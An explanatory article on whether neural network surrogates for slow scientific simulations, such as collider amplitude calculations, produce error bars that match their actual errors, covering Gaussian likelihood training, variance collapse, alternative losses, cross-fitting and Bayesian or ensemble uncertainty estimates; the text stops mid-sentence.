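# Calibration of neural network surrogates in science: do their predicted error bars match their errors?

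## What is a scientific surrogate, and when is its error bar right?

A surrogate is a fast model that scientists fit to the inputs and outputs of a slow simulation and use in its place. Surrogates are now often neural networks, and many of these return both a prediction for each input and a standard deviation that serves as the prediction's error bar. The error bar is useful only if it matches the network's errors.

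In particle physics, for example, theorists predict how often each possible outcome should occur when the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN smashes protons together. The rate depends on the scattering amplitude, a function of the energies and directions of the incoming and outgoing particles. Physicists square the amplitude's size and multiply by factors they already know well, so the amplitude is the hard part to calculate. They expand its square in powers of a small coupling, and each term is much harder to calculate than the one before (Bresó-Pla, Heinrich and colleagues, *Interpolating amplitudes*, 2024).

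The surrogate's input x is a phase-space point, which is one particular set of particle energies and directions. With the masses fixed, describing a collision takes two numbers if two particles come out, five if three come out, and eight if four come out. A realistic simulation needs the amplitude at millions of such points.

Computing time becomes prohibitive at the second correction in the expansion. Pozzoli (2026), in *Two-loop amplitude for the associated production of a top-anti-top pair*, computed this correction for collisions that produce a top quark, its antiparticle and a W boson. Each phase-space point takes around an hour. He evaluated 224,640 points and interpolated between the results; run one after another, the evaluations would take more than 25 years. One part of the corresponding correction for a top pair with a Higgs boson is faster, taking about five minutes at most points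 but much longer toward the highest energies, according to *Two-loop amplitudes for ttH production* (2024). A trained network needs microseconds, as Dubey, Bahl and colleagues note in *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (2026).

Bahl, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Trust Learned Loop Amplitudes*, describe the usual way to build a surrogate. Theorists run the slow, full calculation only at a limited number of phase-space points, fit a network to the resulting table of inputs and outputs, and replace the calculation with the network in the simulation program. When a collision produces two particles, ordinary interpolation on a two-dimensional grid is enough. With three particles the grid has five dimensions, and both the number of points and the interpolation become hard to manage, which is much of the reason for using networks.

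Surrogates in other fields work the same way. The code EDGE2D-EIRENE simulates the plasma at the edge of a fusion device. In *Machine learning surrogates for multi-geometry EDGE2D-EIRENE studies of MAST Upgrade* (2026), a run of the code takes a median of 2.61 hours on four processor cores. A network that predicts one summary quantity takes under 2 milliseconds, and a set of twelve such networks takes about 21 milliseconds.

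### Why a prediction needs an error bar

Suppose the network returns 10.0 at a phase-space point that nobody has computed. That number is hard to use without knowing how wrong it might be, and finding its exact error would mean running the slow calculation that the surrogate is meant to avoid. The error matters because physicists look for new particles partly in small disagreements between predicted and measured rates. If the two rates differ by 3%, and nobody knows whether the network is accurate to 0.1% or to 5%, the disagreement could be a discovery or the result of a badly fitted network.

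Dubey and colleagues write that without a reliable uncertainty estimate, a surrogate prediction "cannot be used for LHC physics". Collider physics has unusually strict standards, but Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, regard a result without an uncertainty as incomplete in any area of physics.

One overall accuracy figure for the network would not be enough, because any such figure has to weight some inputs more than others. Bresó-Pla and colleagues weight each region of phase space by its contribution to the total collision rate, and they note that a small overall error then guarantees only low precision for the rare collisions at very high energy. Demanding the same relative precision everywhere would instead put most of the effort into regions where the LHC will record few events or none. Either way, a physicist who cares about one region wants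 an error estimate for that region.

The simulation program can avoid the problem by using the surrogate only to select collisions and running the true amplitude on the ones it keeps. Bahl and colleagues say this requires a comparatively large amount of computation, and for an amplitude that takes an hour per point, it gives up much of the time the surrogate saved. They prefer to replace the true amplitude entirely, which means relying on the error bar alone to account for the surrogate's errors. The error bar is useful even to a physicist who never feeds it into an analysis. Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accurate Surrogate Amplitudes with Calibrated Uncertainties* that a reliable uncertainty estimate is key to justifying the use of a network.

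### Two outputs, and the pull

The simplest way to get an error bar for every input is to give the network a second output. Nix and Weigend did this in the mid-1990s in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, using one output unit to estimate the target's mean and another to estimate its variance. Such a network is called heteroscedastic, meaning that the spread can vary with the input. For an input x, it returns a mean μ(x), which is the prediction, and a standard deviation σ(x). The training data don't include correct values of σ(x), so the network learns σ(x) from its own prediction errors, usually by minimizing the Gaussian negative log-likelihood.

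In *MadNIS at NLO*, De Crescenzo, Mariño Villadamigo and colleagues (2026) use the same two outputs for collider amplitudes that span five to seven orders of magnitude. For targets with such a wide range, a network often learns the logarithm. If its σ is small, it is then a relative error on the amplitude, so a σ of 0.02 on the logarithm becomes a σ of 0.2 on an amplitude near 10.0.

Take that case. The network returns μ = 10.0 and σ = 0.2, and the slow simulation, when someone finally runs it, gives y = 10.3. The pull is the prediction error divided by the predicted standard deviation:

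t = (μ − y) / σ = (10.0 − 10.3) / 0.2 = −1.5

The prediction was too low by 1.5 error bars. It is hard to tell from one pull whether that is bad. If errors follow a Gaussian distribution with the predicted standard deviation, a miss of 1.5σ or more happens about 13% of the time, so this one is not alarming. If the network had returned the same mean with σ = 0.05, the pull would have been −6, and Gaussian errors of that size almost never occur.

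So calibration is a property of many predictions together. A network is calibrated when its stated uncertainty agrees with the observed error: 68% intervals contain the truth 68% of the time, 95% intervals contain it 95% of the time, and so on. If the errors are Gaussian, the pulls of a calibrated network have mean 0 and width 1. There are two ways to miss:

- An **overconfident** network has error bars that are too narrow for its errors. If the pulls have a width of 1.5, the interval μ ± σ contains the truth only about half the time, when it should do so 68% of the time.
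- An **underconfident** network has error bars that are too wide. If the pulls have a width of 0.5, the same interval contains the truth about 95% of the time.

Underconfidence is usually safer than overconfidence, but an inflated error bar can hide a real disagreement between theory and measurement.

Calibration is also different from accuracy. A network that is typically off by 3 on amplitudes near 10 can be perfectly calibrated with σ = 3, but it would be too inaccurate to be useful. A calibrated σ(x) gives the typical size of the error at inputs like x, which depends heavily on which inputs count as "like x". It does not predict the particular error at x. If it did, every pull would be exactly +1 or −1, and the pulls would not form a bell curve.

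### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

An error bar can be wide for two reasons. The first is data uncertainty, called "aleatoric" in the machine-learning literature, which is spread in the outputs that more data would not remove. For example, radioactive atoms of the same kind decay after different times, and a simulation that draws random numbers gives different answers when run twice on the same input. The second is model uncertainty, called "epistemic", which is doubt about the fitted function. More data would reduce it, because far fewer curves fit ten thousand training points than fit ten.

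Many networks can be compatible with the same training data, each with its own μ(x) and σ(x). The total variance at x is the average of their σ²(x), which represents data uncertainty, plus the variance of their μ(x), which represents model uncertainty. If every network predicts σ = 0.2 and their means have a standard deviation of 0.1, the total standard deviation is √(0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.22. A single heteroscedastic network has only one μ(x), so it cannot estimate model uncertainty.

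The line between noise and model uncertainty depends partly on the model. Haußmann and colleagues use the roll of a die, which is random to anyone who does not track its motion in detail, to show that a richer model can make apparent noise predictable. Model uncertainty also depends on the choice of model. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (Bahl, Elmer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fit to two data points, which leaves no uncertainty if the model is a straight line but infinite uncertainty if it is a parabola.

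Collider physicists mostly use the terms "statistical" and "systematic" instead. These correspond only approximately to epistemic and aleatoric, respectively, though the 2024 paper on calibrated surrogate amplitudes roughly equates them. In these papers, a surrogate's systematic uncertainty is whatever remains as the training set grows without limit. This includes both noise in the data and the error of a network that is too small to represent the amplitude, which a larger network would reduce. The 2025 paper acknowledges this and adds that one cannot separate the two contributions using the learned σ.

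Haußmann and colleagues therefore use "statistical" and "systematic" to describe where an uncertainty comes from, and "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to describe whether anything could reduce it. For example, intrinsic detector noise is systematic and aleatoric, while a missing higher-order term in the theory is systematic and epistemic. Some errors fall outside all of these categories in practice. If the same constant shift affects all the training data, the network reproduces it, and no learned σ will reveal it.

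### Held-out data and extrapolated inputs

In a simple example, a slow simulation computes a curve at two hundred values of one input x, all between 0 and 1. A network trained on these points predicts the curve and a band of width σ(x) around it. Before training, the scientists also set aside fifty other points from the same range as held-out data, which are drawn like the training data but not used to fit the network. Nearly every held-out point has training points close by on both sides, so the network only has to interpolate across small gaps.

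The input x = 1.5 is extrapolated, meaning that it lies outside the region the training data cover. Countless curves pass close to all two hundred points but diverge beyond x = 1, and the training data don't determine which one is right. Training also adjusted σ(x) to match errors only between 0 and 1, so it put no direct constraint on the error band at 1.5. The network still returns a μ and a σ there, in the same format as anywhere else.

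The edge of the training region is harder to see with five or more inputs. If theorists draw training points in proportion to how often each kind of collision occurs, very few fall in the high-energy tails. *Generative Amplification with Surrogate Monte Carlo* (2026) concerns these tails, where the true simulation produces too few events and the surrogate interpolates smoothly or even extrapolates. The surrogate is attractive there because simulated events are scarce, but that scarcity also makes its error bar doubtful.

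Haußmann and colleagues warn that most methods for estimating uncertainty are calibrated only if new inputs come from the same source as the training data. When they don't, whether the error bars widen depends on the method. Held-out data do come from that source, and their true answers are already known. A scientist can therefore often establish that the error bars match the errors between 0 and 1, where the training data lie, but that agreement may not hold at 1.5.

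## How does a network learn to predict its own error, and how does the training fail?

The Gaussian negative log-likelihood lets a network learn σ(x) from its own prediction errors. Training can fail if a flexible network fits its training points so closely that σ shrinks towards zero, or if points with a large σ lose almost all influence on the predicted mean.

### The loss and its minimum

A Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ gives an output y the probability density

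p(y) = exp(−(y − μ)² / (2σ²)) / (σ√(2π))

Training looks for the network weights that make the training outputs as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product over training points into a sum, and flipping the sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. The constant ½ log 2π does not affect where the minimum lies, so each point contributes

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ

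and the loss is the average over the training set. Nix and Weigend used this loss in 1994, and Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, call it the de facto method underlying many modern approaches.

A larger σ makes the first term of the loss smaller and the second larger. At a fixed input x, let S be the expected squared error, E[(y − μ)²]. The expected loss is S/(2σ²) + log σ, and its derivative with respect to σ is −S/σ³ + 1/σ. This is zero when σ² = S, so the σ that minimizes the expected loss at x is the root-mean-square error at x.

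If S is 0.04, for example, the loss is lowest at σ = 0.2, where it is −1.11. Halving σ to 0.1 raises the loss to −0.30, while doubling σ to 0.4 raises it only to −0.79. An error bar half the optimal width therefore raises the loss more than one twice the optimal width.

A training set usually has only one output per input, so nobody can measure S at a single x. The network can still estimate S because σ(x) is fairly smooth, so its value at x reflects the squared errors at many neighbouring training points. If σ(x) can change sharply between neighbours, it can match each training error separately, and then it doesn't predict the errors on new inputs.

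The expected squared error at x is the variance of y at x plus the squared distance between μ(x) and the true mean (Regier 2026, *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*). If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the mean prediction is off by 0.1, the best σ is about 0.14. The learned σ therefore includes both the noise and the network's error in predicting the mean.

The loss also calibrates the network on its training points, on average. Multiplying every σ by the same factor α changes the average loss by log α + (1/α² − 1)·T/2, where T is the average squared pull over the training points. The slope at α = 1 is 1 − T, which must be zero at a minimum, so T = 1. Regier proves this for Gaussian networks whose standard deviations can all be rescaled together, provided that the loss has a finite minimum. The result applies only to errors on the training points, but users need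 to know about errors on new points.

### Variance collapse

A network fits its predicted mean to the training points, so its errors there are usually smaller than its errors on held-out data. If the typical training error is 0.01 and the typical held-out error is 0.03, the network learns σ = 0.01, and the held-out pulls have a width of 3. With Gaussian errors, the interval μ ± σ would then contain the truth about 26% of the time instead of 68%.

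A very flexible network can do much worse, because it can shrink its predicted variance toward zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to the variance σ² is (σ² − r²)/(2σ⁴), where r is the residual, y − μ. If the network passes exactly through a training point, r is zero and the gradient is 1/(2σ²), which is always positive. Every training step then lowers the variance, and the steps get larger as the variance shrinks. The loss can fall forever because its log σ term has no lower limit.

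If the network fits even one training point exactly, it can lower the Gaussian loss without limit by shrinking σ there. *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2024) showed that this loss has no valid minimum for an infinitely flexible model with no penalty on its complexity. Training a mean alone on squared error is much safer, because the loss stops at zero once the network fits every point, and large networks often predict new points well even then. Regier contrasts this with the Gaussian loss, where a network of ordinary size can still push σ down to the smallest number the computer can represent. Programmers often set a minimum σ to keep the loss finite, but that minimum is a number they chose, not an estimate of the error.

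Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, measured how severe the collapse is on QM9, a dataset of calculated quantum-chemical properties for about 130,000 small molecules. They trained a network on 110,000 molecules for up to 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) and kept the version whose predicted mean was most accurate on held-out molecules. For the energy of the lowest empty electron orbital, the average negative log-likelihood on test molecules was 212. The log σ term is negative here, so the average squared pull must have exceeded 400, which means the root-mean-square ratio of error to predicted standard deviation was more than 20.

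In most cases the collapsed networks had ranked the inputs by uncertainty correctly and had only the overall scale wrong. When Jordahn and colleagues multiplied every variance by one constant, fitted on 10,000 held-out molecules, the score fell to −2.28. They found little collapse on their two tabular datasets, which cover house prices and the release years of songs. They suspect this is because training stopped there before the networks could fit every point.

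The usual defence is early stopping, which means halting training when the score on held-out data stops improving. Regier followed one run in which a network estimated 200 unknown quantities from 10,000 simulated examples. The mean prediction improved until epoch 337, while the calibration of σ worsened throughout. Stopping at the best held-out likelihood meant stopping at epoch 278, when the mean was not yet at its best and σ was already too small. Jordahn and colleagues stopped when the mean was best, and their networks collapsed far more severely than Regier's. The tasks and networks differ, but the stopping rule probably explains much of the difference in severity.

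Regier also derives the gap between training and held-out errors. At the same inputs, the expected squared error on a fresh output exceeds the error on the training output by twice the covariance between the training output and the prediction. The gap therefore grows as the network fits more of the noise in its training outputs. For a deterministic simulator, this covariance is zero because a fresh output is identical to the old one, so the gap comes entirely from inputs the network has not seen. The QM9 calculations are also deterministic, so variance collapse can evidently happen without noise.

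### Unequal gradients

The gradient of the loss with respect to the predicted mean μ is (μ − y)/σ². If the prediction misses by 0.5 at two training points, with σ = 0.1 at one and σ = 1.0 at the other, the gradients have magnitudes 50 and 0.5. Training therefore corrects the mean a hundred times more strongly at the point with the smaller σ.

This weighting is sensible for noisy data. An output with a noise level of 1.0 carries much less information than one with a noise level of 0.1, and ordinary weighted least squares uses the same 1/σ² factor. But the weighting causes problems when σ is large because the network has fitted a region badly. Once σ has grown to match the size of the residual r, the gradient is 1/|r|, so worse fits get weaker corrections. A residual of 0.1 produces a gradient of 10, while a residual of 2 produces a gradient of 0.5. Seitzer and colleagues analysed this cycle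 in 2022, building on earlier work by Skafte and colleagues.

Stirn and colleagues demonstrated this failure on a toy problem in 2023. They drew about 500 noisy points from the curve x·sin(x), nearly all between x = 2.5 and x = 7.5, and added two isolated points at 0.5 and 9.5. A network trained only on squared error fitted both isolated points. The network with the standard Gaussian loss quickly fitted the crowded region, but it missed the point at 9.5 badly and raised σ there. It had not corrected this after 20,000 epochs. On a ship propulsion benchmark, the same loss gave a root-mean-square error of 0.533 on outputs scaled to unit variance, compared with 0.0247 for the squared-error network.

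Recent experiments disagree about how common the problem is. Jordahn and colleagues mostly did not see it on molecules, face photographs and tabular data, where the standard loss gave means about as accurate as squared error did. They suggest that earlier studies may have stopped training at the best likelihood, before the mean had converged, and then attributed the inaccurate means to the optimization.

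Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, found that scores varied widely between runs when training sets were small. They trained 50 networks at each of nine training-set sizes, from 10 to 2,000 points, drawing a new training set each time. They scored each network with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole predicted distribution with the true output. On Kin8nm, a dataset about the motion of a robot arm, the scores varied most at 500 points. The root-mean-square difference between a single run's score and the average over runs was 40.4% there, and only 14.0% of runs came within 10% of the average. On bicycle rentals in Seoul, the largest such difference was 93.6%, at 100 points.

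Training four times longer, for 2,000 epochs, did not remove the Kin8nm instability, so incomplete training cannot be the whole explanation. The size of the training set may matter more. Jordahn and colleagues had at least 13,000 training points in every comparison. Many surrogates are trained on fewer, because a simulation that takes hours per run may produce only a few hundred or a few thousand.

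### Changing the loss

Seitzer and colleagues proposed the simplest correction, β-NLL, in the same 2022 paper. It multiplies each point's loss by σ^(2β), with β between 0 and 1, and holds that factor constant when computing gradients. The gradient for the mean becomes (μ − y)·σ^(2β)/σ². They recommended β = 0.5. The table shows the size of the gradient for the two points above, each with a residual of 0.5.

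| Loss | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian loss | 50 | 0.5 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Squared error | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The extra factor in β-NLL multiplies the whole gradient, so the gradient for the variance vanishes at the same σ as before. For the same reason, β-NLL does not prevent variance collapse. If the residual is zero, the gradient for the variance is σ^(2β)/(2σ²), which is positive, so the variance still falls. The QM9 results agree with this. For the orbital energy, β-NLL scored 81.4 before the constant rescaling, which is better than the standard loss's 212 but still means the error bars are far too narrow.

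β-NLL did steady the training on small datasets. Zhan and colleagues fitted a power law to the way the run-to-run variance falls as the training set grows, and used the fit's R² to measure how smooth the decline is. On Kin8nm the standard loss gave 0.158 and β-NLL gave 0.950. Giving the standard loss ten random restarts only reached 0.583. β-NLL also raised the figure from 0.530 to 0.976 on the Seoul data. This is decent evidence that the loss contributes to the instability, although, as the authors acknowledge, it does not establish the mechanism. It is also evidence about consistency between runs, and a network could be consistently overconfident.

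**Stop-gradient training** keeps the learning of σ from affecting the mean. In most two-output networks, the mean and σ share all their layers except the last one or two. Stirn and colleagues train the mean and the shared layers on squared error alone, and only the final σ layers on the Gaussian loss. A stop-gradient operation blocks the σ gradients before they reach the shared layers. The mean therefore gets the same updates at every step as in a network without a σ output, which let Stirn and colleagues prove that adding σ never makes the mean less accurate, though it cannot make it more accurate either.

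In 2023 tests on eleven standard datasets, stop-gradient training tied for the most accurate mean on all eleven, while the standard loss did so on one. Stop-gradient training also had or tied for the best calibration on eight. Later results on larger networks are less favourable. In the QM9 experiments, it had a worse test likelihood than the standard loss on all ten molecular properties, even after rescaling.

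Jordahn and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Suppose the mean depends only on one input, x₁, and the noise only on another, x₂. Training layers only for the mean does not push them to keep information about x₂, and the σ layers on top cannot recover what is lost. In *CAAL*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) try a compromise for computationally demanding simulations of atmospheric particles. They train the mean on squared error but let the σ loss influence the shared layers with a weight of 0.1. They report gains from combining this loss with a new rule for choosing which points to label, so the gains cannot be attributed to the loss alone.

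Another option is to train σ in a separate network. In *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, Bahl and colleagues did this for an ensemble (several networks trained on the same task) to get one σ for the ensemble's average prediction. They found that training the σ network at the same time as the ensemble helped keep it from collapsing. With a separate network, σ describes the error of the average prediction, but the σ network still learns from errors on the training points.

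With **natural parameters**, the loss stays Gaussian, but the network outputs η₁ = μ/σ² and η₂ = −1/(2σ²) instead of μ and σ². The user can calculate μ and σ from these. The gradient with respect to η₁ is μ − y, with no division by σ², so the two example points get η₁ gradients of equal size. The gradient with respect to η₂ is (μ² + σ²) − y², the predicted value of the squared output minus the observed value.

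Bahl and colleagues compared the standard Gaussian loss, a Gaussian loss with natural parameters, and squared error on a collider amplitude for two gluons producing two photons and a gluon, using about 770,000 noise-free training points. The standard Gaussian loss gave the most accurate mean, followed by squared error and then natural parameters, which also gave a much narrower range of σ values. When they added 5% noise everywhere, the two Gaussian versions performed about equally well and squared error did worse. They suspect that natural parameters would help only when the noise level varies between inputs.

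The standard loss did best here, which is somewhat surprising. Without noise, a large σ can only mean a poor fit, and that is where unequal gradients should do harm. The result suggests that the harm is small when training data are plentiful, at least for this amplitude. Replacing the standard loss as a precaution may therefore reduce accuracy. But the comparison covered accuracy and the spread of σ, so it does not establish which loss gave the best-calibrated error bars.

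Natural parameters do not prevent variance collapse either. In the QM9 experiments, they scored 346 on the orbital energy before rescaling, worse than the standard loss.

### Penalizing complexity

Regularization adds a penalty for complicated functions, usually based on the size of the network's weights. It addresses variance collapse directly, because a network that cannot pass through every training point leaves residuals from which it can learn σ. Wong-Toi and colleagues argued in 2024 that the penalty on the mean is essential, because their mathematical description has no valid solution without it.

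The penalty's strength is hard to choose. They trained networks over a grid of two settings, the overall strength of the penalty and its split between the mean and σ. With a weak penalty, the mean passed through the training points and σ collapsed. With slightly more penalty on the mean, the network could switch abruptly to a nearly constant mean, with σ accounting for all the variation in the data. A useful region lay between these extremes, but its position differed between datasets. To find it, they searched along one diagonal of the grid, which reduces the tuning from two settings to one.

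On five of six datasets, their networks predicted a σ closer to the size of the actual test errors than β-NLL did. Their mean was more accurate on three datasets, less accurate on two and equally accurate on one. On a housing dataset, the regularized network's mean squared error was 1.22 on standardized outputs, roughly what a constant prediction would score, so the search does not always avoid the flat solution. Jordahn and colleagues also object that this tuning is often infeasible for large models, which are expensive to train even once.

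### Learning σ from held-out errors

The losses above all estimate σ from errors on the points used to fit the mean. An old alternative is to estimate it from errors on held-out points. Nix and Weigend trained the mean first, froze it, and fitted the variance on held-out data, then trained both together in a final phase.

Jordahn and colleagues revived the middle step for large modern networks. They train an ordinary network on squared error and freeze it. Then, for each layer, they use held-out data to fit a linear function that predicts the variance from that layer's activations. The final prediction averages the resulting Gaussians, one per layer, all with the same mean. Using the earlier layers matters because the last layer often lacks the information needed to estimate σ.

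On nine of the ten QM9 properties, this method had the best test likelihood, even after the competing methods were rescaled on the same held-out molecules. The largest gains were on molecular energies. On the internal energy at absolute zero, the method scored −3.46 and the best competitor scored −2.98 (lower is better). On the internal energy at room temperature, it beat the competitors with as few as 200 held-out molecules. β-NLL did better on the two tabular datasets.

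The approach also works on networks that take too much computation to retrain. UMA and AllScAIP, two models trained on 100 million molecular calculations, predict the energies of arrangements of atoms in place of slow quantum-chemical calculations. Compared with giving every prediction the same σ, the linear variance estimates with 10,000 held-out examples improved the negative log-likelihood from 0.290 to −1.36 for UMA and from −0.354 to −1.94 for AllScAIP.

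A better likelihood did not guarantee accurate intervals. Across the 13 prediction tasks outside the two large models, the averaged version's 80% intervals were too wide, containing the true value 88.6% of the time. A version that fed all the layers into one variance estimate had 80% intervals that contained the true value 81.7% of the time, but its 99% intervals did so only 96.9% of the time.

Held-out data cannot be used to train the mean network, which matters when each simulation takes an hour. Regier's cross-fitting avoids most of this loss. He divides the training data into ten equal parts, called folds, and trains ten mean networks, each on all the data except a different fold. Every training point then has a prediction from a network that was not trained on it. He fits σ to the residuals of those predictions, then pairs the σ network with one of the ten mean networks to make new predictions.

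Unlike a surrogate, Regier's networks estimate a simulation's hidden inputs from its output, but the training problem is the same when the network outputs a Gaussian. His main comparison used 200 unknown quantities, 10,000 training examples and a problem whose exact answer is known. For the cross-fitting row below, he averaged three mean networks per fold.

| Method | Average squared pull on test data (ideal 1) | Mean squared error (exact answer 0.200) |
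|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian loss | 1.095 | 0.234 |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 1.082 | 0.233 |
| Stop-gradient loss | 1.090 | 0.235 |
| Cross-fitting | 0.993 | 0.212 |

Changing the loss alone left the networks overconfident. The best evidence for the cause is a control experiment in which Regier kept the cross-fitting procedure but fitted σ to residuals from networks that had been trained on those points. The mean was exactly as accurate as before, but the average squared pull rose to 1.150.

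The error bars in this example are only about 5% too narrow (an average squared pull of 1.095 corresponds to a pull width of about 1.05), and one constant factor applied after training corrects that. The gain in accuracy is larger, because the mean network can train as long as necessary without ruining σ. Regier tested the two alternatives with the settings he had tuned for the standard loss, and he tried β-NLL only with β = 1. In a harder problem, where the spread of the answers varied by orders of magnitude, the average squared pull was 1.505 with the standard loss and 1.007 with cross-fitting using one network per fold.

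He then applied the method to gravitational lensing, in which a massive galaxy distorts the image of a more distant one. The network reconstructs the undistorted source as a grid of 256 pixels, using a more flexible distribution than a Gaussian. Cross-fitting lowered the average squared pull from 1.196 to 1.025 and the mean squared error from 0.124 to 0.050. Training took about an hour, compared with less than ten minutes for the standard method.

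Cross-fitting's advantage over the standard loss shrinks or disappears in easier settings. With 2 or 10 unknown quantities in the main test problem, the two performed almost identically, and with 50, cross-fitting was slightly worse. With 200 unknowns, the gap in test log-likelihood shrank from about 64 at 1,000 training examples to about 1 at 100,000. If the simulator is fast enough to produce new examples at every training step, the network never trains on the same point twice, so the problem does not arise.

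An amplitude surrogate with one output and several hundred thousand training points looks more like these easy cases. But the QM9 networks also had one output and 110,000 training points, and most collapsed when trained until their predicted mean was most accurate. A large training set is therefore not enough reason to trust a σ learned from the training errors.

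## What does a predicted standard deviation measure when the simulator has no noise?

Many simulators return the same output every time they run on the same input. The calculation of a collider amplitude at a fixed order of the perturbative expansion is one example. A network trained on such a simulator still predicts a σ(x) above zero. Because the training data have no noise, this σ(x) measures the typical size of the network's own misfit near x.

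### σ as a record of misfit

Without noise, the learned σ reflects only the error of the predicted mean. That error is fixed at each input, not random. The network predicts slightly too high at some inputs and slightly too low at others, and a smooth σ(x) settles at the root-mean-square error over nearby inputs.

The misfit can come from a network that is too small, an unsuitable architecture, or too little training or data. Bahl and colleagues (2024) varied the network and kept the data the same. They used 1.1 million phase-space points of the two-photon amplitude from the comparison of losses, gg → γγg (g for gluon, γ for photon). They used 70% of the points for training, 10% to choose the best version of each network, and 20% for testing.

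The median predicted σ was 5% of the amplitude with one hidden layer, 1.0% with two, 0.56% with three, and 0.38% with five or six, where the improvement stopped. The remaining σ came largely from the architecture. The squared amplitude stays the same if the whole collision is viewed from a moving frame or if the two photons swap places, but a plain network has to learn this from examples. When the researchers added frame-independent products of the particles' momenta as inputs, σ fell to about 0.1%. A network that also processed particles of the same type with the same weights reached 0.005%, and training for twice as many epochs reduced this to 0.004%.

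σ therefore fell more than a thousandfold, and the whole drop was in the part of the uncertainty that machine-learning papers label "data uncertainty". The errors shrank along with σ, since the pulls of the single networks stayed close to a Gaussian of width 1. The main exception was the one-layer network, which did poorly on the smallest and largest amplitudes. The size of σ does not show its cause, however. Finding out that the last 0.38% came from the architecture required changing the architecture and training again.

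Guth, Mojahed and Sapsis (2023), in *Evaluation of machine learning architectures on the quantification of epistemic and aleatoric*, learned a single σ for all inputs, and they advise against doing this on noise-free data because it caused numerical convergence problems. They used two simulators. One calculates the bending forces on a ship in heavy seas and is noisy because random waves precede each wave episode. The other solves an equation for deep-water waves and is deterministic.

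Their networks had eight hidden layers of 250 nodes and at most 10,000 training points, so they could probably fit nearly every point exactly, which would drive σ toward zero. Bahl and colleagues had about 770,000 training points and mostly smaller networks. The predicted σ therefore seems usable only if the network still has some error on its training points.

Statisticians use a similar term for the gap between a simulator and the real world. In 2001 Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed a way to calibrate computer models against measurements. In its simplest form, a measurement equals the simulator's output plus a discrepancy δ(x) plus measurement noise. The discrepancy is the error that remains even with the simulator's best settings. Like σ(x), it accounts for structured misfit, not randomness. But δ(x) has a sign and varies smoothly, so a simulator that is too high at x is probably too high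 nearby as well, whereas σ(x) gives only the size of the error.

The discrepancy δ is also a gap between the simulator and reality, whereas a surrogate's σ covers the gap between the network and the simulator. A network that perfectly reproduced a wrong simulator would have σ = 0, so its error bar would include none of δ.

### Splitting the variance

Estimating model uncertainty takes many networks that all fit the data. Suppose each has weights θ, a mean μ_θ(x) and a standard deviation σ_θ(x), and let μ̄(x) be the average of the means. Pick a network at random and draw an output y from its Gaussian. The distance from y to μ̄ has two pieces:

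y − μ̄ = (y − μ_θ) + (μ_θ − μ̄)

Squaring this and averaging gives the variance of y. The cross term vanishes because y − μ_θ averages to zero for every network, which leaves

total variance = average of σ_θ² + variance of μ_θ

This is the law of total variance, and its two terms are the data and model uncertainty introduced earlier. Without noise, the first term is entirely misfit.

If every network overshoots by 0.1 at x, the variance of their means is zero, so only σ can reflect the shared error. If the networks instead scatter independently around the true value, their errors appear in the variance of the means, but they can also appear in σ, because each network learns σ from its own errors. In their 2025 follow-up, Bahl and colleagues therefore write each network's σ², when the simulator has no noise, as the squared shared error plus some fraction of the variance of the means. The total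 variance can then count part of the same error twice.

The split is clearest with large training sets. In the 2024 study, the variance of the means in a Bayesian network shrank toward zero as the training set grew, while the average σ levelled off. With small training sets, σ also depended on the amount of data, so the two parts did not cleanly separate the uncertainty that more data would reduce from the uncertainty that would remain.

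### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network replaces each weight with a probability distribution, usually a Gaussian with its own mean m and width s. The user first chooses a prior, which is a distribution over the weights before any data come in. The ideal result of training is the posterior, the distribution over the weights given the data, but nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network. The common approximation, variational inference, searches among independent Gaussians for the distribution q closest to the posterior. It minimizes

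loss = KL(q, prior) − expected log-likelihood of the training data under q

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior. If the prior has mean 0 and width s₀, each weight contributes log(s₀/s) + (s² + m²)/(2s₀²) − ½, which is zero for a weight that keeps its prior distribution. Narrow distributions for the weights that matter to the fit increase the likelihood term, which outweighs the KL term more as the training set grows. Those distributions therefore narrow with more data, and the variance of the predicted means shrinks.

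To make a prediction, the user draws a set of weights from q, runs the network, records μ and σ, and repeats this many times. The average of the σ² values gives one part of the predicted variance, and the variance of the μ values gives the other.

Independent Gaussians usually describe the neighbourhood of a single good solution, as Haußmann and colleagues note, so the scatter can miss quite different solutions that fit equally well. Ordinary training can set an unneeded weight to zero, but in a large Bayesian network the weight's mean can go to zero while its width returns to the prior's width, which adds random noise to every prediction. Bahl and colleagues avoided this noise in networks with more than three hidden layers by making only the last layer Bayesian. They then needed narrower priors in deeper networks, although a broad range of prior widths gave similar pulls.

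### Plain and repulsive ensembles

An ensemble is easier to build. The user trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and takes the standard deviation of their means as the model uncertainty. The loss makes the networks agree near training points, but their predictions can diverge far from them. The compute required rises in proportion to the number of networks. On the ship problem, Guth and colleagues found that the spread became significantly more accurate when they went from two networks to three, with noticeable further gains up to about ten. They used eight.

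Dropout makes an ensemble from one trained network, which takes less compute than training several. It switches off a random share of the nodes on every run, so repeated runs on the same input give different outputs. The spread of those outputs depends on the share the user picks. In the ship tests, the pulls had heavy tails when dropout removed 25% of the nodes, which means overconfidence. They were about right at 50% and too narrow at 75%. The data were the same each time, so part of this "model uncertainty" came from the user's choice of share.

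Nothing in the training of a plain ensemble makes its spread match the posterior. If several networks converge to the same function, the spread is too small. A repulsive ensemble adds a penalty for similarity. For network i, the extra term in the loss is

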